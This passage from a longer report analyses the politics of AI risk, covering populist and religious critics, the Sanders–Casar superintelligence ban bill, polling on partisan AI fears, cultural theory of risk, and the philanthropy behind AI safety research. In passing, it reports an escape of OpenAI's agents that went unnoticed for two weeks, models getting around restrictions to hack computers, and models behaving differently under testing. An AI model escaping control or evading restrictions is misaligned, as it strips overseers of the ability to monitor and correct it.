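An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, while spies would have to judge from outside which training run had gone too far. Better algorithms make this harder by reducing the computing power a dangerous project needs. A government that guesses wrong might bomb an ordinary data centre and start a war. MIRI's researchers judged this kind of standoff unacceptably risky.

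### The people and the technology elite

The political scientist Cas Mudde defined populism in 2004 as an ideology that divides society into a "pure people" and a "corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. He called it "thin" because it settles few policy questions, so populists borrow the rest of their programme from socialism, nationalism or another tradition. In arguments about AI, populists see the elite as the AI company executives who are gambling with everyone's jobs and lives without permission. Egalitarians fear the same companies but pay more attention to differences among ordinary people, such as race and income.

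The best-known critic on the American right is Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump. In September 2026 he spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". He also wanted to cut China off from American AI before regulating AI at home.

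Bannon is a nationalist too, but he disagrees with the administration about what winning the AI race means. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and promised that AI would never replace human beings. Right-wing populists doubt that promise. If machines did nearly all the work, a country could win the race while most of its citizens lost out, because its output and military strength could keep growing after employers stopped needing workers and the government stopped needing their taxes.

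Some Republican senators have put these fears into bills. In 2025 Josh Hawley introduced one that would make the Energy Department test advanced systems and, within 360 days, recommend permanent federal oversight. Officials would study threats to jobs and civil liberties, and consider "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely. That option would alarm a libertarian whichever party proposed it. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a summary from Marsha Blackburn's Senate office, describes a 2026 bill under which developers would owe users a duty of care and certain companies would report every quarter on layoffs linked to AI. An earlier summary from her office includes both rules to protect children from chatbots and a programme to collect data on possible loss of control. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on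 training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

### Faith and human dignity

Religious critics add an objection that does not depend on the chance of an accident. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary" in the Future of Life Institute's announcement of a statement on superintelligence (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) bases human dignity on creation in the image of God rather than on what a person can do, and warns against treating AI as a substitute for God.

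On this view, building a superintelligent system could be wrong even if it obeyed every instruction. The system might care for the old, teach the young and do everyone's work without failure, yet still deprive people of duties that give their lives meaning. Better tests would not answer that objection, nor would paying the unemployed an income fully answer it.

Moore and Walter Kim, another evangelical leader who signed the statement, want AI that helps people. They distinguish useful tools from machines that nobody can control, but the distinction is hard to apply to work. Software that reads scans helps the doctor who uses it but also lets the hospital hire fewer doctors. Critics can also say that believers may refuse such machines for themselves but should not forbid them to people who find meaning outside work. This argument is weaker if employers, rather than workers, decide whether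 to use the machines.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious populist proposal comes from the left. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that companies were losing control of their technology and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. As evidence of the loss of control, he cited the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover.

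The bill has four main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban extends to systems with "precursor" traits, such as an ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research.
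- **A temporary pause.** Developers would have to stop work at once on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a federal charter, and the department's approval before they released a model.
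- **Penalties.** Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.
- **Diplomacy.** The government would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and support them with export controls and other measures.

The programme combines populist language with technocratic regulation. Sanders attacks an unaccountable elite, but his bill would give a cabinet department, advised by a board of experts, the power to license an industry. This is partly consistent with his criticism, because Congress could change or abolish the department, whereas voters cannot dismiss a chief executive.

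There is a deeper tension between Sanders's fears of oligarchy and of uncontrollable superintelligence. If nobody can control superintelligence, it will not keep the oligarchs in power for long. If they can control it, the danger is tyranny or inequality rather than extinction. Someone unsure which is true can reasonably support a ban for both reasons, but only the second danger would remain once researchers learned to control such systems. Many safety researchers would then lift the ban, while an egalitarian would first want to know who owned the systems.

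In June, Sanders introduced a separate bill on ownership, which would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. His Senate office described it in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The two bills may conflict, because a public that owned half of OpenAI would gain from its growth, and politicians would be under pressure to loosen restrictions that lowered the fund's value.

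Libertarian critics object most to the ban on precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the ban covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits. Sanders and Casar said in September that current models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw products already in use, although Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI. The word "possess" could also cover anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

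Supporters can reply that the law already bans making nuclear weapons, without waiting for one to explode, and Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those in nuclear law. But nobody can yet say reliably which abilities lead to superintelligence, whereas physicists can define a nuclear weapon. The definition of superintelligence is similarly imprecise, because current models arguably already match human performance on a broad range of tasks. Tighter definitions would answer much of this criticism. The traits have one advantage over a compute threshold, since they would cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

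People who worry about superintelligence are divided over the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

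The bill has not become law, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and hoped some Republicans would support it. Reason notes that the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

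### Shared remedies and shared reasons

An unusual alliance formed behind such proposals on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. It soon had almost 65,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon as a signatory alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

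The wording made this possible because the statement is a single sentence that gives no reason for the prohibition and does not specify who would enforce it, in which countries, or at what level of capability. One condition appeals to people who trust scientists and the other to people who want the public to decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on an outcome without agreeing on the principle behind it. Courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, so the lack of a shared philosophy does not make the statement insincere.

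The signatories' own explanations, which Hardin collects, differ widely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to find a way "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and the public to have a stronger say. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and Moore considers it immoral to build. If scientists solved the problem of control, Bengio might drop his objection, but Moore probably would not. The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is permanent, so someone could sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradicting themselves.

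The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside the statement to show that the public agreed. Sixty-four percent of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

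The allies share some reasons, especially the belief that private companies should not make this decision alone. In March 2026 the institute published 33 principles for a "pro-human" movement. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that they include keeping people in charge of AI and preserving their liberty. Bannon and Sanders both attack oligarchs, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that they already shared an opposition to data centres.

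China is the hardest test of the alliance, because Sanders wants a treaty with Xi and Bannon wants a quarantine. In terms of the second payoff table, Sanders is trying to raise the probability that China holds back. Bannon's plan might make it less dangerous for America to hold back alone, because a China without advanced chips would race more slowly. If a quarantine raised America's score for holding back against a racing China from 14 to anything above 30, holding back would be America's better choice whatever China did. But Chinese companies may learn to make the chips themselves, and China would have less reason to admit inspectors under a quarantine.

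The disagreement is smaller in legislation than in public appearances, since the Sanders–Casar bill also allows for export controls. Both men could vote for a narrow domestic ban like Casar's without settling their differences over China. Such a ban would be easier to pass than a treaty, but it would restrict only the United States until China agreed to something similar.

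## Do political values predict which AI risks people fear?

The alliance between Sanders and Bannon is surprising only if people's politics normally determines what they fear. *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, sets out the best-known theory that it does, called the cultural theory of risk. Surveys since 2021 allow a fair test of this theory on AI. Until about 2025, they mostly show that Republicans and Democrats had similar worries about AI but disagreed about what to do. Polls from 2026 suggest that their worries have begun to differ too.

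### Group, grid and four outlooks

In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan divides cultural theory into two claims. The first is that belief in particular dangers helps sustain particular ways of life. A community that blames misfortune on rule-breakers, for example, gives everyone a reason to keep the rules. The second is that individuals come to believe in the dangers that support the way of life they prefer. Someone who admires commerce will tend to doubt that factory smoke is harmful, because the harm would justify restricting factories, while someone who thinks commerce produces unjust inequality will more readily believe that the smoke is harmful.

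Douglas described ways of life on two axes. "Group" is how much people depend on one another and act together. "Grid" is how much a person's sex, age, family or office determines what they may do. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) explains how the axes combine into four outlooks. The table adds what each outlook seems to imply for AI.

| Outlook | Group | Grid | Likely attitude to AI |
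|---|---|---|---|
| **Individualism** | Weak | Low | Doubts most of the dangers, which would justify limits on business, and fears state control |
| **Egalitarianism** | Strong | Low | Fears AI that widens inequality or strengthens companies and the police |
| **Hierarchy** | Strong | High | Trusts AI that officials and experts run, and fears AI that undermines their authority |
| **Fatalism** | Weak | High | Expects precautions to make no difference |

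Individualism and egalitarianism correspond fairly closely to the libertarian and egalitarian visions of safe AI. Technocrats are harder to place. They trust expert institutions, as hierarchists do, but according to the theory, hierarchists dismiss warnings that make the people in charge look incompetent, as MIRI's do.

Early surveys used a separate scale for each outlook. People often gave inconsistent answers within a scale, and many scored high on two opposed outlooks, so the theory made no definite prediction about them. Kahan and his collaborators instead place each person on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the other runs from individualism to communitarianism, a preference for collective responsibility. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "The women's rights movement has gone too far".

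Kahan's version of the theory has no fatalists. He thinks a person with weak group and high grid is like the cowboy in old Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict rank. Such a person may worry little about climate change but a great deal about social deviance threatening order. On these scales, Sanders and Bannon would probably be far apart on hierarchy but on the same side on individualism, because both want society to restrain business. So their agreement about superintelligence is less of a problem for the theory than it first appears.

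### Weaknesses of the theory

The effects are usually modest. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic, concluded that the outlooks explain only about 5 to 10 percent of the variation in how risky people consider various hazards. If you had to guess each person's answer to a survey question knowing nothing about them, your best guess would be the average answer. "Explained variation" is the percentage by which your average squared error falls once you know people's values. If values explain 10 percent of the variation, knowing them reduces your typical error by only about 5 percent.

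The scales also work less well outside the United States. Borozdina and colleagues put the same twelve statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. In Seoul, people's answers to the statements about hierarchy were not consistent with one another, and the four outlooks predicted political ideology and environmental concern less well than in Arkansas. Kahan accepts Douglas's point that his own scales have an American flavour, and suspects that they would perform poorly in translation. He thinks researchers should write new statements for each country, which is reasonable but makes countries harder to compare.

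Some of the statements nearly repeat the opinion that researchers want to explain. One of Kahan's items for individualism is that government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". Anyone who agrees will probably oppose regulating AI too, but we learn little from this about how dangerous they think AI is.

Causation is the hardest thing to establish. Most studies survey people only once, so they cannot show that values produce fears, and a person might get both from a political party or a news channel. Some cultural theorists think that the outlooks belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move from one institution to another. An engineer could then worry about AI at home but dismiss the worry at work. Kahan doubts this, but he suggests settling it with an experiment that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried, in which researchers would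 move people between institutions at random and see whether their fears change.

### American attitudes before ChatGPT

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of the theory on AI. It uses an April and May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course on AI at Georgia Tech. The survey covered AI in general and six uses, including medical diagnosis, crime prediction and weapons. Respondents said whether they and society would benefit, whether they supported the use of AI, and whether they wanted careful management or government regulation.

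The researchers compared the adults' answers with four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and "techno-skepticism", an unease about new technology and the people who develop it. They adapted the first two measures from Kahan's scales. A model that included political orientation, age, income and perceived benefit explained 8.4 percent of the variation in support for regulation, and adding the four values raised this to 20.1 percent. The values therefore explain some differences in support that are not explained by whether people are liberal or conservative. Even so, the full model's typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than if one guessed the average for everyone.

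Part of the increase probably has little to do with politics, because the statements used to measure techno-skepticism include "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which is almost a question about AI. The combined figure does not show how much individualism and egalitarianism contributed by themselves.

Individualists were more favourable to AI, as the theory predicts, but so were egalitarians, which contradicts the theory and earlier research on other technologies. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies, perhaps because a machine seemed less prejudiced than a boss. Researchers already had strong evidence of bias in such systems, but the public may not have heard of it. The results for weapons fit this explanation. Egalitarians were more likely than others to support AI weapons among the public,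 but less likely among the students. If the students' training explains the difference, egalitarian values lead people to fear AI only after they learn how it affects equality. But the students also differed from the public in age, sex, income and nationality, so training may not be the explanation.

Conservatives expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to support its use, but they also had doubts about government and wanted less regulation. More generally, people who expected to benefit from AI were much more likely to support its use, but their expectations had little effect on whether they wanted regulation.

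This study is weaker evidence for the theory than its headline figure suggests. The researchers asked about benefits and support, and inferred little about particular fears. They also assumed that values cause attitudes to AI, and acknowledge that a model with different causal directions could fit the same answers. The definition of AI they gave respondents mentioned spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis, which are very different from the agents that now alarm people.

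### British worries about police and welfare

*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British Social Attitudes series, more directly addresses which risks people fear. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI, and the researchers subtracted concern from benefit to give each use a score between −3 and +3. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third.

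"Libertarian" here describes a person's views on matters such as prison sentences, obedience in schools and censorship, which the standard British scale covers, rather than a belief in free markets. A libertarian on this scale may well be a socialist. The table gives average scores for five of the uses.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting cancer from scans** | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
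| **Facial recognition in policing** | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| **Judging who will repay a loan** | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| **Deciding who qualifies for welfare** | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Driverless cars** | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Politics mattered most to opinions of AI in policing and welfare, which had divided left and right long before AI was used in them. It made almost no difference to opinions of AI in cancer detection, where nearly everyone wants the same result.

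Left and right often saw similar benefits but differed in their concerns. About 35 percent of each group thought mental health chatbots beneficial, for example, but 68 percent of the left and 59 percent of the right were concerned about them. Sixty-three percent of the left feared that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45 percent of the right. For welfare decisions, 23 percent of the left and 8 percent of the right worried about discrimination. Sixty-two percent of the left expected robotic care assistants to lead to job losses, compared with 44 percent of the right. Both groups welcomed the technology for cancer scans, but 27 percent of the left and 17 percent of the right worried that it would work less well for some groups of people.

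This is good evidence for one part of cultural theory. People on the left paid more attention to harms that violate egalitarian values, whatever they thought of the technology overall. But the effects were small. Political outlook, ethnicity, income, age, education and digital skills together explained 16 percent of the variation in scores for facial recognition and 1 percent for mental health chatbots.

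Sippy and colleagues report that support for regulation was "equally high" on the left and the right, but their detailed figures show a small gap. Seventy-six percent of the left and 70 percent of the right said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and 58 and 55 percent, respectively, said the same of approval by a government regulator. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for income, education and other characteristics. The gap on laws was wider between libertarians, at 77 percent, and authoritarians, at 67 percent. Income and digital skills appeared to matter more than politics, but the researchers seem to have compared having digital skills with moving one step along a political scale, which would understate the importance of politics.

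### Local officials in the United States

Elected politicians usually have firmer party loyalties than voters, so a political divide over AI should be easier to find among them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. The officials said what they expected AI to do by 2050 and which policies they thought would help.

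Republicans and Democrats differed significantly on only 2 of the 17 expected impacts, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were somewhat more pessimistic about both. But the parties differed on 14 of the 16 policy questions, all except stricter data privacy rules and a ban on police use of facial recognition. Democrats were more supportive in all 14 cases.

Democrats and Republicans differed most over policies that already divided them before AI. On a five-point scale, they were an estimated 1.7 points apart on a universal basic income and 1.3 points apart on higher corporate taxes, but only about 0.6 points apart on rules to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Many Republicans were evidently rejecting familiar Democratic policies rather than the idea of restraining AI.

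The survey's design makes the contrast more convincing in one respect, because each official answered at least half of the questions on impacts but only a third of those on specific policies. The researchers were therefore more likely to detect party differences on impacts, yet they found few. However, they counted "don't know" as a neutral answer, which could hide some disagreement, and up to a quarter of officials gave that answer on some impacts. When the researchers estimated those missing opinions instead, 21 more differences became significant, counting all the characteristics they examined and not only party.

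Between the two surveys, conducted before and after the launch of ChatGPT, support for regulation rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, though the researchers surveyed different officials each year and could not rule out chance as the reason Republicans moved further. Expectations about specific impacts barely changed, but the share of officials who expected AI to be bad overall by 2100 rose from 35 to 55 percent.

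### Less divisive than climate change

Climate change is a highly politicised risk, and Americans' political ideology predicts their views of climate scientists much better than their views of AI scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether scientists in different fields are competent, honest, careful and useful. Ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in views of climate scientists in 2023, compared with 7 percent for AI scientists in 2024 and 2 percent in 2025. On a five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. Ideology also predicted support for federal spending on climate research but not on AI research.

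These questions were about scientists, and someone can respect AI researchers and still fear what they are building. Respondents rated AI scientists most negatively on causing unintended consequences. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

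*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reached a similar result by reanalysing an August 2024 survey of 5,255 American adults. Respondents rated their concern about six dangers: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, false information, weaker human connection and job loss. They also answered three questions about trust in AI, excitement about it and its regulation. The researchers used a statistical method to sort respondents by their pattern of answers, and settled on four groups.

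The groups differed mainly in how worried they were. The most alarmed group, 29 percent of the public, was typically "extremely concerned" about all six dangers. No group feared bias but dismissed job loss, or the reverse. Party, ideology, age, income and other characteristics barely helped to predict which group someone belonged to, scoring 0.025 on a scale where 1 would be perfect, though this statistic usually runs lower than the usual measure of explained variation. Republicans were slightly more likely than comparable Democrats to be in the most alarmed group, but so were liberals compared with comparable conservatives.

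Rafe and colleagues also found that the people most alarmed about AI were the most worried about speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel. They see this as evidence for cultural theory, because fears of different hazards go together. The evidence is weak, because Douglas and Wildavsky held that each outlook leads people to notice some dangers and ignore others. A person who worries about everything may simply be anxious or habitually tick the strongest answer.

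The British survey found more selective fears partly because of how the researchers asked. Its respondents picked their concerns from a list for each use of AI, whereas the Americans rated every danger in turn. People can easily rate six dangers as extremely worrying, but when they pick from a list, they choose the one or two that come to mind first.

By 2025 Republicans and Democrats in the United States were about equally worried about AI, though Democrats had been less worried in earlier years. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties differed more in which regulators they trusted. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States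 to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

People seem to have judged each regulator by who was running it. The survey on trust dates from March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office. A general dislike of regulation cannot explain these figures, because it would have made Republicans less trusting of both regulators.

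### Polls from 2026

Democrats and Republicans may no longer be about equally concerned about AI. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, compared with one point in Pew's survey fifteen months earlier. The two polls used different questions, so part of the gap may already have existed in 2025. A Republican then could have been more concerned than excited about AI without thinking its risks very serious.

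A change in opinion is more likely to be real if it appears in a poll that tracks the same subject over time, such as the Axios Harris poll, which asks Americans about the reputations of large companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that by May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them and Republicans had become more positive. Egalitarians tend to connect dislike of a company with fear of its product, although the two are different.

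The parties were closer on regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation in October. Overall support had risen six points since December 2025, to 66 percent, and only 12 percent wanted less regulation. Democratic polling firms run Navigator, but question wording alone is unlikely to explain a Republican majority of that size.

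| Survey | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hatz and colleagues, 2022 (officials)** | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% |
| **Hatz and colleagues, 2023 (officials)** | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |
| **Pew Research Center, June 2025** | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| **YouGov, September 2026** | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
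| **Navigator Research, October 2026** | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

The last two rows show that the parties now differ more about the danger than about the remedy, whereas the local officials differed more about the remedy. But people who agree on "more regulation" may want different rules. A Republican who wants to keep chatbots away from children and a Democrat who wants audits of hiring software would give the same answer.

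Some fears about AI are too widespread to belong to one party. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The first is an egalitarian aim and the second is a central aim of the AI safety community, and most people evidently want both.

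A Politico poll in September found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that they were divided over whether to slow AI development if the country might fall behind as a result, and that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise a lead over countries such as China.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February survey, Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, a change from earlier years. According to The Next Web (2026), 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to do so, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop AI responsibly. Navigator found that people most trusted experts independent of both.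 This would support technocratic regulation only if the experts could stay independent of the government that gives them power.

AI regulation is still less partisan than most issues. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 22 percent of both Democrats and Republicans said she would have done about the same. On immigration, only 7 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans said so.

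### Fears, remedies or both?

The American studies from 2021 to 2023 imply that politics shapes remedies more than fears, while the British study implies the reverse. Much of the contradiction comes from the questions. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects on jobs, health, democracy and war, where failures would harm everyone. Sippy and colleagues asked about police officers and welfare claimants, subjects that already divided people. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues found a pattern like the British one when they asked Americans about particular uses of AI. Older and more conservative Americans were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of using it to predict crime.

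The questions about remedies also differed. The American officials had to agree or disagree that "AI should be regulated by the government", and government regulation has divided Republicans from Democrats for decades. The British respondents ticked anything that would make them more comfortable, and someone who dislikes big government can still find a law against a particular use of AI reassuring. National politics may also have mattered. A Conservative prime minister hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, so right-wing Britons had little reason to see AI regulation as a left-wing cause.

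A simple model shows how fears and remedies can come apart. Suppose someone supports regulation when

*h* × *e* > *c*

where *h* is the harm that person expects from AI, *e* is the share of it that the government would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the rules. Take a Democrat and a Republican who both expect 10 units of harm and put the cost at 3. If the Democrat thinks the government would prevent half of the harm and the Republican thinks it would prevent a fifth, the benefits are 5 and 2, and only the Democrat supports regulation. If both then come to expect 20 units of harm, the benefits are 10 and 4, and both support it. Something like this may have happened among local officials in 2023, when Republicans became much keener on regulation without becoming Democrats in other respects.

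The model also accounts for why Democrats in the 2026 polls trust the government less than Republicans do but want more regulation from it. A person who expects enough harm from AI can want rules even if she thinks the government will enforce them badly. If the Democrat expects a harm of 20, and her estimate of the share the government would prevent falls from a half to a fifth, the benefit of regulation is still 4, which is more than the cost.

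Political values therefore affect people's fears by drawing their attention to particular harms, mostly where AI is part of an older dispute. They also affect views on remedies, because trust in whoever holds office affects what people think the government can do. Until 2025, neither these values nor this trust had much influence on how worried Americans were overall.

There are two plausible explanations for the gap in fear that YouGov found in 2026. One, from cultural theory, is that people had little idea in 2021 of how AI would affect equality, and that egalitarians turned against it once they learned, as the Georgia Tech students already had in the case of weapons. The other is that President Trump promotes AI, so party loyalty leads Democrats to distrust it and Republicans to defend it. If values explain the gap, egalitarian Republicans should have become more worried too, and the gap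 should outlast the administration. If party loyalty explains it, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely, and it should shrink or reverse once a Democratic president promotes AI. The reversal in trust fits party loyalty better. To find out which explains the gap in fear, researchers would need to measure the same people's values and party before and after a change of president.

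## How research communities choose which risks to study

Voters and legislators can argue only about dangers that someone has described to them, and most of those descriptions come from researchers. If nobody studies how often hiring software rejects disabled applicants, or whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, legislators will have no figures to cite on either problem. The politics of AI risk therefore depends partly on what a few thousand specialists choose to study and on who pays them.

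Most of these specialists belong to one of two communities. The AI ethics community shares the egalitarians' concern with present harm. The AI safety community works on controlling advanced systems, on alignment (making such systems pursue the goals that people intend) and on catastrophic risk. The names don't make the difference clear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. An audit of a biased loan model would then qualify. They argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

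### How funders rank causes

Effective altruists, who try to find where a donation will do the most good, paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, interviewed people in and around the movement to learn how they turn a moral outlook into grants. Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, tractability (how much good more work would do) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on them).

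How a donor ranks risks depends heavily on which people the donor counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor has $10 million. Malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, would save 2,000 people. AI safety research might instead cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If the donor counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the research has an expected value of 800 lives, and the nets are the better choice. A longtermist also counts people who would never be born after an extinction. If there are a trillion of them, the research is worth about 100,000 lives, fifty times as much as the nets. But if the research cuts the risk by only a thousandth as much as the donor assumed, the nets are again the better choice, and no trial can establish which figure is right. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues called such expected values "kind of like magic numbers".

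Donors also had trouble finding experts to consult. The largest funder of AI safety has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with Cari Tuna. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote that no academic field had expertise on risks from advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had thought more about them than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. The foundation therefore judged the new field partly on the advice of people who had helped to invent it. Funders of any new subject face this difficulty, and if they all waited for independent experts, the subject would never start. Still, relying on these advisers gave one group's picture of the future a large early advantage in money and staff.

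Not all effective altruists welcomed the change. The philosopher Peter Singer had reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy described tension between the movement's leaders and its other members. Taillandier and colleagues also found two rival ideals of giving, a technocratic one based on steady progress under expert guidance and a decentralized one based on the pursuit of disruptive breakthroughs. Its emphasis on decentralization and disruption brings the second ideal closer to the libertarian vision.

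Foundations with more egalitarian aims pay for AI research too. The table gives some examples from both sides, not totals.

| Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Open Philanthropy, 2017** | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| **Open Philanthropy, 2025** | One call for technical safety research | About $40 million |
| **Ford Foundation, 2021** | DAIR | $1 million over three years |
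| **Ford Foundation, 2023** | DAIR | $1.1 million over two years |
| **Ford Foundation, 2023** | Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini | $1.33 million over three years |
| **Ten American foundations, 2023** | AI in the public interest | Over $200 million pledged |

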